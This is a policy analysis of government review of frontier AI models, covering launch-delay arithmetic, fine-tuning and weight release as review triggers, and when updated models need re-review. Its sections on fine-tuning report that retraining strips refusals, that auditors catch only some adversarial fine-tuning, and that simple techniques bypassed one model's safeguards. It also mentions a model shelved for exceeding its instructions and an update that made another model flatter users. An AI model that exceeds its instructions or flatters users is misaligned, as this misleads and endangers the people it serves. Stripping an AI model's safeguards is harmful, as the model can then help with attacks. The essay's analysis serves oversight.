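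Anthropic's launches from June to September 2026 show roughly what these numbers mean in practice. The company released models on June 9, July 24, September 1, September 22 and September 28, at intervals of 45, 39, 21 and 6 days. The table makes the pessimistic assumption that each review could begin only on the day Anthropic launched the model. It also assumes that officials could review several models at once.

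| Model | Actual launch | With a 30-day review | With a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | July 9 | September 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | August 23 | October 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | October 1 | November 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | October 22 | December 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | October 28 | December 27 |

Either a 30-day or a 90-day review would delay every launch equally, leaving the intervals between them unchanged. A 30-day delay is shorter than the first two intervals, so Opus 5 would have come out before Fable 5.1 was ready for review. With a 90-day delay, customers would have received Opus 5 a month after Anthropic had finished its successor, Opus 5.5. Companies would be selling models that were already out of date internally, and a law intended to improve oversight would widen the gap between what developers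 use and what the public can examine.

The delays would be much longer if the government had only one team and reviewed Anthropic's models one at a time. At 30 days each, the first three models would follow the dates in the table, but Opus 5.5 would not be released until October 31 and Sonnet 5.5 until November 30. At 90 days each, Sonnet 5.5 would reach customers on September 2, 2027, more than eleven months late.

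The number of teams needed follows from a simple formula:

reviews in progress = launches per day × days per review

The five launches came on average about 28 days apart, so reviewing Anthropic's models alone would occupy roughly one team if each review took 30 days, and slightly more than three if each took 90. If four other developers launched models at the same pace, the government would need about five teams for 30-day reviews, eleven if it used the 30-day extension every time, and sixteen for 90-day reviews. S. 5616 authorised $50 million for its office. That might have been enough for sixteen small teams, but skilled evaluators are scarce and AI companies pay them very well.

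Developers could avoid much of the delay by submitting models early. A 30-day review that began on the first of Claude Mythos Preview's 42 days of internal use would have finished 12 days before the announcement. A 60-day review would have delayed the announcement by 18 days, and a 90-day review by 48. But early submission gives up part of the advantage of reviewing at release, because the developer may still be training the model and adjusting its safeguards. The reviewer would have to check at the end that the final version had not changed in any way that mattered. Some of the five launches might also have avoided some delay by qualifying for a shorter review as modest updates to earlier models.

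Given these figures, 90 days looks too long as a standard review period for hosted models. Thirty days seems workable if developers can file early and the reviewer has enough staff, with an extension for models that raise a specific concern. The 14 days that some companies wanted would be enough to repeat a developer's main tests, but probably not to look for dangers the developer had missed. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) already advises developers to consider allowing for the government's 30 days in their launch schedules, though the order does not require this.

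### Harms that come too early, and launches that tests can stop

Review that begins at release comes too late to prevent harms like the July breach of Hugging Face. And if a reviewer forbids the release of a dangerous model, the developer can still use it internally, perhaps to build the next one.

Reviewers also face strong pressure to approve a model when review comes late. A launch date could slant an AI company's own tests, much as the Ninth Circuit feared in *Metcalf*. An outside reviewer has no money at stake but may come under political pressure. In May 2026, Sacks, Meta head Mark Zuckerberg and xAI head Elon Musk all spoke to President Trump between a Wednesday night and the next morning, when he postponed his executive order, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Company leaders who can get that kind of hearing over a voluntary scheme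 will surely seek one when an official is holding up one of their products.

The strongest evidence that a late test can still stop a launch is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because it tended to exceed its instructions. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a report that the company had planned to release it in October. OpenAI acted on the test results even though it had already paid for the training and its rivals were launching new models every few weeks.

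OpenAI's decision to stop the release is only one case, and the decision was unusually easy. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it hoped to build later models from the same base, so it had not lost all the money it spent on training. It had also just been through a summer of embarrassing security incidents. A company with no other competitive product might have interpreted the same test results more favorably. Because OpenAI stopped the release itself, the case is stronger evidence for testing before release than for having a government do the testing. An outside reviewer would matter most where a developer found similar results and wanted to release the model anyway.

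Even a good test before release will miss some problems. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, calls such testing important but "not enough" and wants developers to also report harmful events after release. Those reports would be especially useful to a reviewer with only 30 days, because they would show which kinds of problems the reviews tend to miss.

### The argument over making clearance mandatory

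The White House's main objection to mandatory clearance is that it would slow American companies down. When Trump postponed the May order, even though it called only for voluntary review, he said he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. The Washington Times (2026) also quotes him as saying the order "could have been a blocker". National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross made a similar case in September, telling an industry meeting that the administration wanted to avoid a "top-down regulatory regime" applied uniformly across the industry, as MeriTalk's *Cairncross* reports.

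Security is also an argument for speed. The order says that the government wants the best and most secure technology deployed rapidly against threats to the country, and it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who have to repair them, and a long review delays that help. This is a good reason to give defenders access during a review, but a much weaker reason to release the model to the public at the same time, because attackers would get it too.

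The administration relies on voluntary commitments and existing law instead of clearance. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September, which provides for internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of each company's board. The accord has no formal means of enforcement. A new federal task force is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Liability can punish a careless developer and deter carelessness in others, but it normally applies after someone has been harmed.

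The administration is less united than these statements suggest. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared AI-led attacks on the banking system, and that he and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, urged Trump to sign the slimmer order. It also reports that Cairncross was among those who often pushed for more scrutiny. Its sources are unnamed, but the account is consistent with an Axios report, based on a single source, that some of those involved had wanted to make testing mandatory.

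Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of the two sponsors of the American AI Security Act, accepts the aim of beating China but thinks a voluntary system leaves out the companies that most need review. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he praised responsible companies for working with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, and warned that others would not. He said the process "can't be bureaucratic" but "shouldn't be optional". In November he said private testing organisations could help but lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. When he announced the bill in September, New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quoted him as saying its purpose was to deploy AI safely, not to stop it.

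His point about uncooperative companies is hard to answer. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that gives the government 30 days for review may lose customers to one that doesn't, so the scheme penalises the cooperation it depends on. His point about clearances is sound for nuclear, biological and cyber risks, where a tester may need classified information to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous. It applies less to problems like the one in GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's staff found without the government's help. Foreign competition remains a difficulty, because a rule that delayed only American models could help Chinese ones. The effect would depend on the length of the delay and whether the law also covered foreign models sold in the United States.

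The voluntary system may also be less voluntary than it sounds. In July, a news article on Rep. Lieu's office website mentioned recent White House clampdowns on OpenAI and Anthropic models over possible security risks. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) notes that outsiders could not tell which models the unpublished framework covered or who had access to it. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that large companies had read the rules but most open-source developers had not, and that a coalition from left and right wanted them published.

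A developer facing informal pressure under secret rules has little protection. The executive order expressly gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. S. 5616, by contrast, would have entitled a rejected developer to an explanation, a second review and an appeal. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who wrote part of BGR's analysis, mentions the industry's fear that a voluntary system will later become mandatory. Smaller companies may have more to fear from a voluntary system that becomes mandatory in practice without becoming law.

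## Does opening fine-tuning access or releasing weights need its own review?

A developer can change what outsiders can do with a model without changing the model. Suppose a company sells access to a model in June and publishes the same weights for download in August. In June it could filter requests and close abusive accounts, but from August anyone with a copy can bypass both controls. A law that requires one review of each new model would not cover the August release, because the model is not new.

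### What the developer can take back

A new tool or permission, such as letting a hosted model search the web or send email, is the easiest of these changes to reverse. The developer can switch it off within hours but can't undo what the model has already done with it. Tools can still add a lot of risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had learned almost nothing about biological threats in training but could answer questions about them when given relevant documents. A search tool could therefore restore some of the knowledge a developer had deliberately left out of training.

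Models customised through a hosted fine-tuning service stay on the provider's machines, so the provider can delete one or close the service. But to delete a dangerous model, the provider first has to identify it among perhaps thousands, and this makes hosted fine-tuning harder to reverse.

Nobody can reverse a release of weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an April update had made the model excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. The company cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working.

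Some developers compromise, for example by letting only approved users download the weights. This is harder to reverse than it looks, because one leak from an approved user has the same effect as publication. If a law makes weight release a trigger for review, the trigger should be the first time anyone outside the developer's control can keep a working copy.

### How easily fine-tuning removes safeguards

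Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. OpenAI tested this before releasing gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that fine-tuning cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while largely preserving its general abilities. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, assuming an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human experts. A reviewer who tested only the released model would have badly underestimated what people could do with it after retraining it.

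Such tests were rare. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported them before release.

Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, with limited success. According to Casper and colleagues, when outside testers attacked the best of these methods, none withstood more than several hundred steps of training. A few newer approaches may resist thousands of steps, but even an attack of that length might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Removing hazardous material from the data before pre-training seems more durable, though results vary. OpenAI, for example, roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss and saw no substantial effect.

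Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which ordinary, harmless training data had this effect, so a customer could make a model unsafe without knowing it.

### How well hosted services can screen

A hosted provider has a chance to catch these problems because it holds the customer's data and both versions of the model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini tested whether an AI auditor could catch them. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to produce eight harmful models, based on attacks from earlier research, and five benign ones. Basic moderation of the training data caught none of the eight attacks. The auditor, which could inspect the data and question the model before and after fine-tuning, flagged the harmful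 models in 56.2 percent of its audits of them, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

Suppose a provider handles 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month, of which 20 are malicious. At these rates the auditor would catch about 11 malicious jobs and wrongly flag about 100 honest customers. Staff could check those 111 cases by hand, so the screening would be useful, but about nine harmful models would still get through.

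The estimate is also fragile because it rests on only 100 audits of benign models, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate means a single false alarm. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the same auditor's detection rate fell to 6.2 percent, although a version with fewer tools reached 45.3 percent. The auditor ran on a 2025 model, and a newer one might do better.

These results support a review when a provider first offers fine-tuning on a frontier model. Reviewing every fine-tuning job in advance would be impossible at this volume, so the reviewer would examine the service. They would run known attacks against the screening and check how quickly the provider could find and delete a bad model.

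### The FRONTIER Act's "substantial modification"

Under the FRONTIER Act, opening fine-tuning access or releasing weights can require a new report. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires a developer to publish a risk report before or when it deploys a frontier model that is new or "includes a substantial modification". The bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing a model weight and adding a new feature. By contrast, the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office, which describes the June draft, mentions a report only for "any new frontier model".

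The bill uses "substantial modification" differently when it defines a frontier model. Its 10^26 computing total includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". The word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are substantial modifications. But they change the model, while the bill's definition of the term covers changes in how the developer deploys it. Releasing weights fits that definition but uses almost no computing, so it would add almost nothing to the total. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Trahan's office adds to the confusion by describing the total as the original run plus "any subsequent substantial modification".

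The mismatch could make it unclear whether a report is due. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to make a released model much better at attacking software, then offers it to the same customers on the same terms. Its lawyers could argue that no report was due because nothing about the deployment had changed. The government could reply that the bill treats reinforcement learning as a substantial modification, or that the new skill is a "new feature".

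The definition is also circular. A change counts only if it "necessitates" an assessment, and each large developer's safety framework must describe how the developer will decide whether a change counts. A company that thought releasing its weights was harmless might conclude that it didn't need an assessment and therefore didn't have to report.

The bill would give a Commerce Department official 180 days after enactment to issue criteria. These would have to settle:

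- whether further training counts if the developer offers the model in the same way as before;
- whether the bill's three examples always count, or only when someone finds an assessment necessary, and who makes that finding;
- how important a new feature has to be;
- whether a fine-tuning service counts once, when it opens, or again whenever the provider adds a more powerful method;
- whether loosening a safeguard is a change in deployment.

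A regulation can clarify a statute but can't contradict it, so Congress would do better to define changes to the model and changes in access separately, and require a report for either.

Even a perfect definition would let the developer publish its report at launch, which is too late if anyone can then download the weights. The bill's emergency power would let the Secretary of Commerce order the developer to stop distributing the weights, but that would not help much because people who already had copies could keep using them.

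### Do open models catch up anyway?

Releasing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible step a developer can take with it. The main objection is that this matters less than it seems, because similar abilities soon become available anyway. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at "only several months".

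GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is a recent example. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai introduced the model on August 14 but held back the weights until August 28 because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. The weights came out 143 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives Anthropic's results from a test of building working attacks on the Chrome browser's code. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. But the lag depends on the task. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is slightly ahead of two leading closed models at finding flaws but behind both at exploiting them.

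The objection is strong when comparable weights are already public, because withholding one more model then achieves little. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning for gpt-oss. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI considered whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the company's High level of danger, and whether its release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. The company's safety group concluded that the model did not reach High even after fine-tuning, and another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

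The argument is much weaker when the comparable model is closed. Mythos Preview existed in April, but attackers could not download it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before models like GLM-5.3 arrived. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in this conclusion, but a delay of a few months clearly helps if defenders use the time to repair software.

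Comparing each release with existing open models can miss a cumulative increase, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If every developer may exceed the best open model by 5 percent, ten releases in a row can raise the level by 63 percent (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though each increase looks minor. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend periodic checks on the cumulative trend. A release can also endanger closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use open weights to look for flaws in similar closed systems.

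GLM-5.3 also shows how much a review's timing matters. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), Z.ai added two weeks of safety evaluation before it published the weights. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, present this staged release as good practice. But a US government testing centre did not publish its assessment until September 17, and Anthropic published its own on September 29. Anthropic's researchers reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. By then Z.ai could not recall the weights. Both assessments would have fitted within an extended 60-day review that began on August 14.

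An American law might not have required that review. ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* puts the model's active parameters at about 40 billion. By the standard formula, pre-training would reach 10^26 operations only with

10^26 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^10) ≈ 4.2 × 10^14 tokens,

about 25 times as many as in the illustrative run with 10^12 active parameters. Unless Z.ai used an enormous amount of reinforcement learning, the model probably falls below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A trigger for weight release therefore needs a lower compute threshold or a test of capability, which is feasible here because the model already exists. Enforcing it against a developer in China would be a separate difficulty.

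### Who should owe the review?

The original developer knows how it trained the model and can fine-tune it to estimate the worst that others could do with it. It is also the last party that can decide not to release the weights, so it should be responsible for the review of that decision. It can't foresee every use, and an attacker may find a technique its staff didn't try. But after the release it will usually learn about misuse only by chance, so delaying the review until then would not tell it much more.

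The provider should also owe the review for hosted fine-tuning. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defences against harmful fine-tuning, describes the provider as fully responsible for safety because the customised model runs on its machines. The customer may understand the purpose of the training better, but a malicious one would lie about it.

After a weight release, only the party that fine-tunes the model knows what it changed. The FRONTIER Act doesn't make clear whether that party would have to file a report, because it puts the duty on a company that "has trained" a frontier model. Suppose a start-up adds a week of training to a downloaded model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. On one reading, the start-up is a frontier developer because all of the model's training counts, while on another it isn't, because only its own computing does. A test based on computing, such as the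 EU's one-third rule for modifiers, would miss someone who spent tens of dollars removing the safeguards.

Licences can impose duties on some later users, but Z.ai's requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. These companies are easy to identify and have reputations to protect. A small group that wanted to use the model for an attack would not need a review, and would probably ignore the requirement if it did apply.

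A law could reasonably require anyone who fine-tunes a model to increase a dangerous ability, and plans to share the result, to assess what the fine-tuning adds. That would reach serious companies and laboratories. But Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have already fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and few of those people would file a report. Model-hosting sites could remove some of the worst versions, though they struggle to identify them among so many and cannot control private copies.

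## When does an updated model need a new review?

Developers keep changing their models after release, and even an unchanged model can become more dangerous when someone finds a new way around its safeguards. A law that requires one review per model therefore needs a rule for when that review is out of date. US agencies have faced a similar problem with projects that take decades to build. Under NEPA, they handle it through supplemental review, a further review of something they have already studied.

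### New information about a dam and a desert

The Elk Creek Dam in Oregon was part of a flood-control project that Congress authorised in 1962. The Army Corps of Engineers finished an impact statement in 1971, added a supplement in 1980 and formally decided to build the dam in 1982. In October 1985, four Oregon groups sued to stop construction, citing two documents newer than the supplement. One was a memorandum in which two state biologists suggested that the dam would harm fishing downstream. The other was a soil survey that could be taken to mean that the water would be muddier than the Corps had predicted.

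The dam was about a third complete when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989). The justices held unanimously that an agency's duty to study a project does not end when it approves the project. The agency must supplement its study if major federal action remains and new information shows that the remaining work will have significant effects it has not already considered. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the answer depends on "the value of the new information to the still pending decisionmaking process". He rejected a duty to supplement the study every time new information appears, because an agency would always be waiting for updates that were out of date by the time it decided.

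The Corps won the case. It had hired two independent experts, who found significant faults in the study behind the memorandum, and it had explained in a formal report why it did not need a supplement. The Court deferred to that technical judgement, but warned judges to check that an agency had really evaluated the new information before accepting its wish to treat a decision as final. The ruling will probably survive the recent withdrawal of NEPA's central regulations, because Stevens relied first on the purpose of the Act and cited the regulations as support.

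Fifteen years later, the U.S. Supreme Court limited the duty in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*. The Bureau of Land Management had approved land-use plans for parts of Utah, and off-road driving there had since increased. An environmental group argued that the increase was significant new information. The Court held that the major federal action was approving a plan, which was complete once the Bureau had done so. Unlike the unfinished dam, the plan left no further action to review, although the Bureau would have to do a new analysis if it amended or revised the plan. Legal Planet's *The problem of stale NEPA reviews* (2013), by a writer who had played a small part on the losing side, criticizes the decision for significantly cutting back supplemental review.

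### Is a released model a finished project?

Suppose a developer releases a model in March after a favourable review and runs it on its own machines. In June, researchers publish a technique that makes the model help with cyberattacks. The developer can add a filter or withdraw the model the same afternoon, so the information is as useful in June as it would have been in March. It would make little sense for the law to treat release as the completed action, as *Norton* treated the approval of a plan, and require no further review until the developer changed the model.

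The same criticism applies to the Utah decision. One of the plans provided for monitoring an area and closing it to vehicles if necessary, so the Bureau still had to decide whether to close it. But plans change through a formal procedure, so it is fairly clear when they must be studied again. A developer can retrain a model every week without any comparable procedure.

The Utah rule works better for published weights. The developer has no decision left to make about copies others have downloaded, though a new finding may still affect its next release.

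A legislator could avoid most of this difficulty by regulating the continued offering of a model as well as its release. The regulated activity would then last as long as the service, so there would always be a decision that new information could affect. Legislators would still have to specify which changes require a new review. The old NEPA regulations required a supplement when there were substantial changes to the project or significant new circumstances or information. Some AI rules use narrower tests based on computing or behaviour. Others use a broader test based on the earlier safety judgement, or let the developer choose the criteria.

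### Compute added

The simplest test measures how much further training a model has received. The best-known version comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a "provider", the party with duties under the AI Act, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it has to document only its changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission says it will still assess each case.

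The one-third figure is a proxy for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Modifiers who cannot know or estimate the original compute can use fallback thresholds.

The test does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that everything that developer does to the model after the large pre-training run, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* describes an earlier, stricter draft, under which a developer's own changes would have produced a new model if they used more than a third of the original compute or, for models with systemic risk, if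 they led to a significant change.

The final guidelines therefore apply a numerical test to outside companies that modify a model, which are the least likely to meet it. At the price assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, so a third of that computation would cost about $46 million. Few outsiders would spend that much on modifying a model, but its original developer might. The developer must still keep the model's technical documentation up to date throughout its life.

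### Three updates of 20 percent

Small updates can add up to a large one. Suppose a model took 10^26 operations to train and then receives three updates of 2 × 10^25 operations each. The threshold of one third of the original training compute is about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, so no single update reaches it. Two updates together exceed it at 4 × 10^25, and all three total 6 × 10^25, or 60 percent of the original.

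The EU rule does not clearly add up successive updates. If the original developer makes the updates, their total doesn't matter, because no amount of further training creates a new model. If another company makes them, the European Commission's FAQ compares "the modification or fine-tuning" with the original model and does not mention earlier modifications. Read literally, this means each update counts separately and the company never becomes a provider. An official could argue that three planned updates are one modification, and the promise of individual assessment leaves room for this.

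The baseline also matters. If the company measures each update against the model's total compute just before that update, the three equal updates come to 20, 17 and 14 percent, because the total keeps growing.

Lawmakers add a model's later training to its original training when they decide which models a law covers. SB 53's definitions, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, count both towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, as do the FRONTIER Act's. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would become a frontier model after an update that used another 2 × 10^25. But the definitions set no higher threshold, so training after that point wouldn't change the model's status under them.

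It would be better to count added training from the last reviewed version. If the limit were one third, the first of the three updates would need no review. The second would bring the total to 40 percent and require one, and the third would start a new count at 14 percent of the newly reviewed model's training. The developer would need one review for the three updates instead of none or three, and it would gain less from splitting its training to avoid review.

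Compute is only weakly connected to risk, however accurately it is counted. The update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering almost certainly used far less than a third of the original compute, and fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with far less than a third too.

### Changes in measured behaviour

A regulator could measure what the model does instead. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to do this. Testers can test and compare the old and new versions, or they can estimate the difference from facts about the modification, such as the fine-tuning method and the amount of data and compute. Estimates are faster and cheaper, but someone first has to check them against direct tests. The one-third rule is an estimate of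 this kind.

A direct comparison of two versions can use their overall scores in different areas or their answers to individual questions. The answers can reveal changes that the scores don't show. Suppose both versions get 80 percent on a test of 1,000 questions, so each gets 200 wrong. If they have no wrong answers in common, they differ on 400 questions. A regulator might not care about most of these differences, but it would care if the new version correctly answered questions about weapons that the old one got wrong.

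Changes in a model's behaviour are usually a better guide than compute to whether it needs a new review. Rewriting the software so that the same model runs more efficiently, or moving it to different hardware, may not change its behaviour, in which case a review would be a waste of time. But a model does need a review if fine-tuning makes it much better at designing biological weapons, however little compute the fine-tuning used.

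The difficulty is deciding how much change is enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold. In their view there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, so the choice belongs to law and policy. Any threshold also has to allow for chance. Suppose a model completes half of the 400 tasks in a hacking test. For two versions of equal ability, random variation would usually produce a difference of no more than

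1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percentage points. A regulator could hardly demand a review because the score rose by 4 points. But three such rises would take it from 50 to 62 percent, which chance would rarely explain. Here too, the developer should compare each new version with the last one reviewed, or it may never find a difference large enough to report.

Tests also miss changes that nobody thought to look for. Ordinary capability tests, for example, might not have caught GPT-4o's flattery. A full set of dangerous-capability tests is also much of the work of a review, so a short, fixed set would be a more practical first step for deciding whether a model needs one.

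Mandatory review would be less of a burden on developers if they could get changes approved in advance. The AI Act allows something similar for high-risk AI systems, its category for sensitive uses such as hiring. A change that the provider planned for in the original assessment does not count as a substantial modification, and this can include changes that occur as a system continues to learn after release. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that this would work for general-purpose models, because nobody can guarantee how such a model will respond to new training data before seeing the data. They also know of no technique for limiting how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. A reviewer could safely approve a move to new chips in advance, but not up to 5 percent more training.

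### Changes in the facts behind the safety judgement

A favourable review depends on facts about what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and who has access to it. Measure 7.6 of the EU's Code of Practice calls for an updated report when the justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. According to Kwon and Casper, the Code requires reassessment of a model with systemic risk when its capabilities change materially, but the developer decides what counts as a material change to its own safety justification.

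This test is close to *Marsh* because it depends on whether anything new would affect the earlier decision. If regulators apply it to outside events as well as to changes in the model, it covers situations that the compute and behaviour tests miss. The table applies all three tests to four examples and assumes that the one-third compute limit also binds the original developer.

| Event | Compute added | Measured behaviour | Facts behind the safety judgement |
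|---|---|---|---|
| The same model moves to faster chips | No review | No review | No review, unless speed affected the judgement |
| A small update makes the model flatter its users | No review | Review, if the tests cover flattery | Review, if the judgement assumed it would not |
| Outsiders find a new way round the safeguards | No review | No review, because the model is unchanged | Review |
| Training compute grows by 40 percent but test results stay the same | Review | No review | Probably no review |

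An incident at one company can also undermine a judgement at another. After the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, any developer that relied on similar methods to contain its models had a reason to recheck those methods, even if its models had not changed.

The test works badly if the original judgement was vague. A statement that "safeguards are adequate" is hard to disprove, so a developer that records little else would have few specific claims to revisit. Reviewers could prevent this by recording the facts they relied on when they approved the model. They might record that its safeguards blocked 95 percent of attacks in a named test and that no customer could let it act on the internet unsupervised. If the safeguards later blocked only 70 percent in the same test, the change would clearly be material.

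The Corps' formal report in the dam case could be a model for another safeguard. A developer that learns of a serious new finding but decides not to reassess its model could be required to file a page or two explaining why. The regulator should defer less to the developer than the Court did to the Corps, because the Corps was a public agency addressing a technical subject, whereas an AI company would be judging a product it wants to keep selling.

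### The developer's own criteria

SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely let developers decide when an updated model needs a new review. Kwon and Casper found that neither law defines which changes require new disclosures between regular reports. The FRONTIER Act's definition of substantial modification also relies partly on each large developer's own safety framework.

There are good reasons to let developers decide when an updated model needs a new review. They understand their models better than legislators do, and they can revise a poor criterion within weeks, while a threshold set by statute may last for years. But a company can relax a criterion that has become inconvenient, and outsiders may not notice.

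*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined how openly developers report changes to their safety frameworks. The study collected the published frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers had published some account of eight of the revisions. For 64 percent of the material changes, readers of those accounts could not have told what had changed and in which direction. Under a looser test, which counted any mention of the general subject as disclosure, the figure was 30 percent. For commitments about when to evaluate a model and which results cross a threshold, the figures were 60 percent on the strict test and 18 percent on the looser one.

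The exact percentages are uncertain. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Most disagreements in the checks were about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part, which affects the strict figure much more than the lenient one.

Several frameworks also lost numbers that would have made them easier to enforce. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of AI "substantially accelerating" AI development. Its later version refers only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement described the new capability levels as sharper. The justices in *Norton* refused to enforce the Bureau's statements about what it would monitor, partly because they expected that enforcement would lead agencies to write vaguer plans. A law that enforces a company's own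 criteria likewise gives the company a reason to avoid precise ones, though Zhu's results do not prove that legal duties made AI developers vaguer.

Current rules on revising frameworks do little to prevent this. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a materially modified framework with a justification. The EU Code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and the developer must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Zhu points out that neither requires a list of every changed commitment. A developer could apparently relax its criteria, update a model the next day and explain the change up to four weeks later. Zhu proposes requiring a complete list of material changes, with the direction of each. For criteria that determine when a review is due, a law could go further and let changes take effect only after the developer publishes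 them.

### Anthropic's change from events to a calendar

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, required a comprehensive assessment when a model became notably better in risky areas, defined as at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The officer in charge of the policy could also call for an assessment at any time. Version 3.0 replaced these triggers with risk reports every three to six months. According to Zhu, Anthropic gave the new schedule in its account of the revision, which ran to more than 14,000 words, but did not say there that it had dropped the fourfold trigger.

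Zhu classifies the change as a weakening, which seems only partly right. Anthropic now has to report at least as often as the old six-month rule required, but it gave up a specific commitment to reassess a model early because of a large jump in ability.

That commitment would not have affected most updates. The three updates in the earlier example multiply the model's compute by 1.6, well short of the fourfold trigger. The model would need fifteen such updates to reach 4 × 10^26 operations, unless better training methods made each one count for more. At one update a month, the six-month rule would apply long before the fourfold trigger. Anthropic had explained that it used calendar time for fine-tuning because it could not precisely measure how much those improvements mattered.

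Fixed reporting schedules work less well when progress comes suddenly. If a jump in ability is equally likely at any time, the average wait for the next report is three months on a six-month schedule and six weeks on a three-month one. A review before release would catch some jumps sooner, but not those in a model that the company uses only internally. SB 53's quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use could also lag behind a sudden jump.

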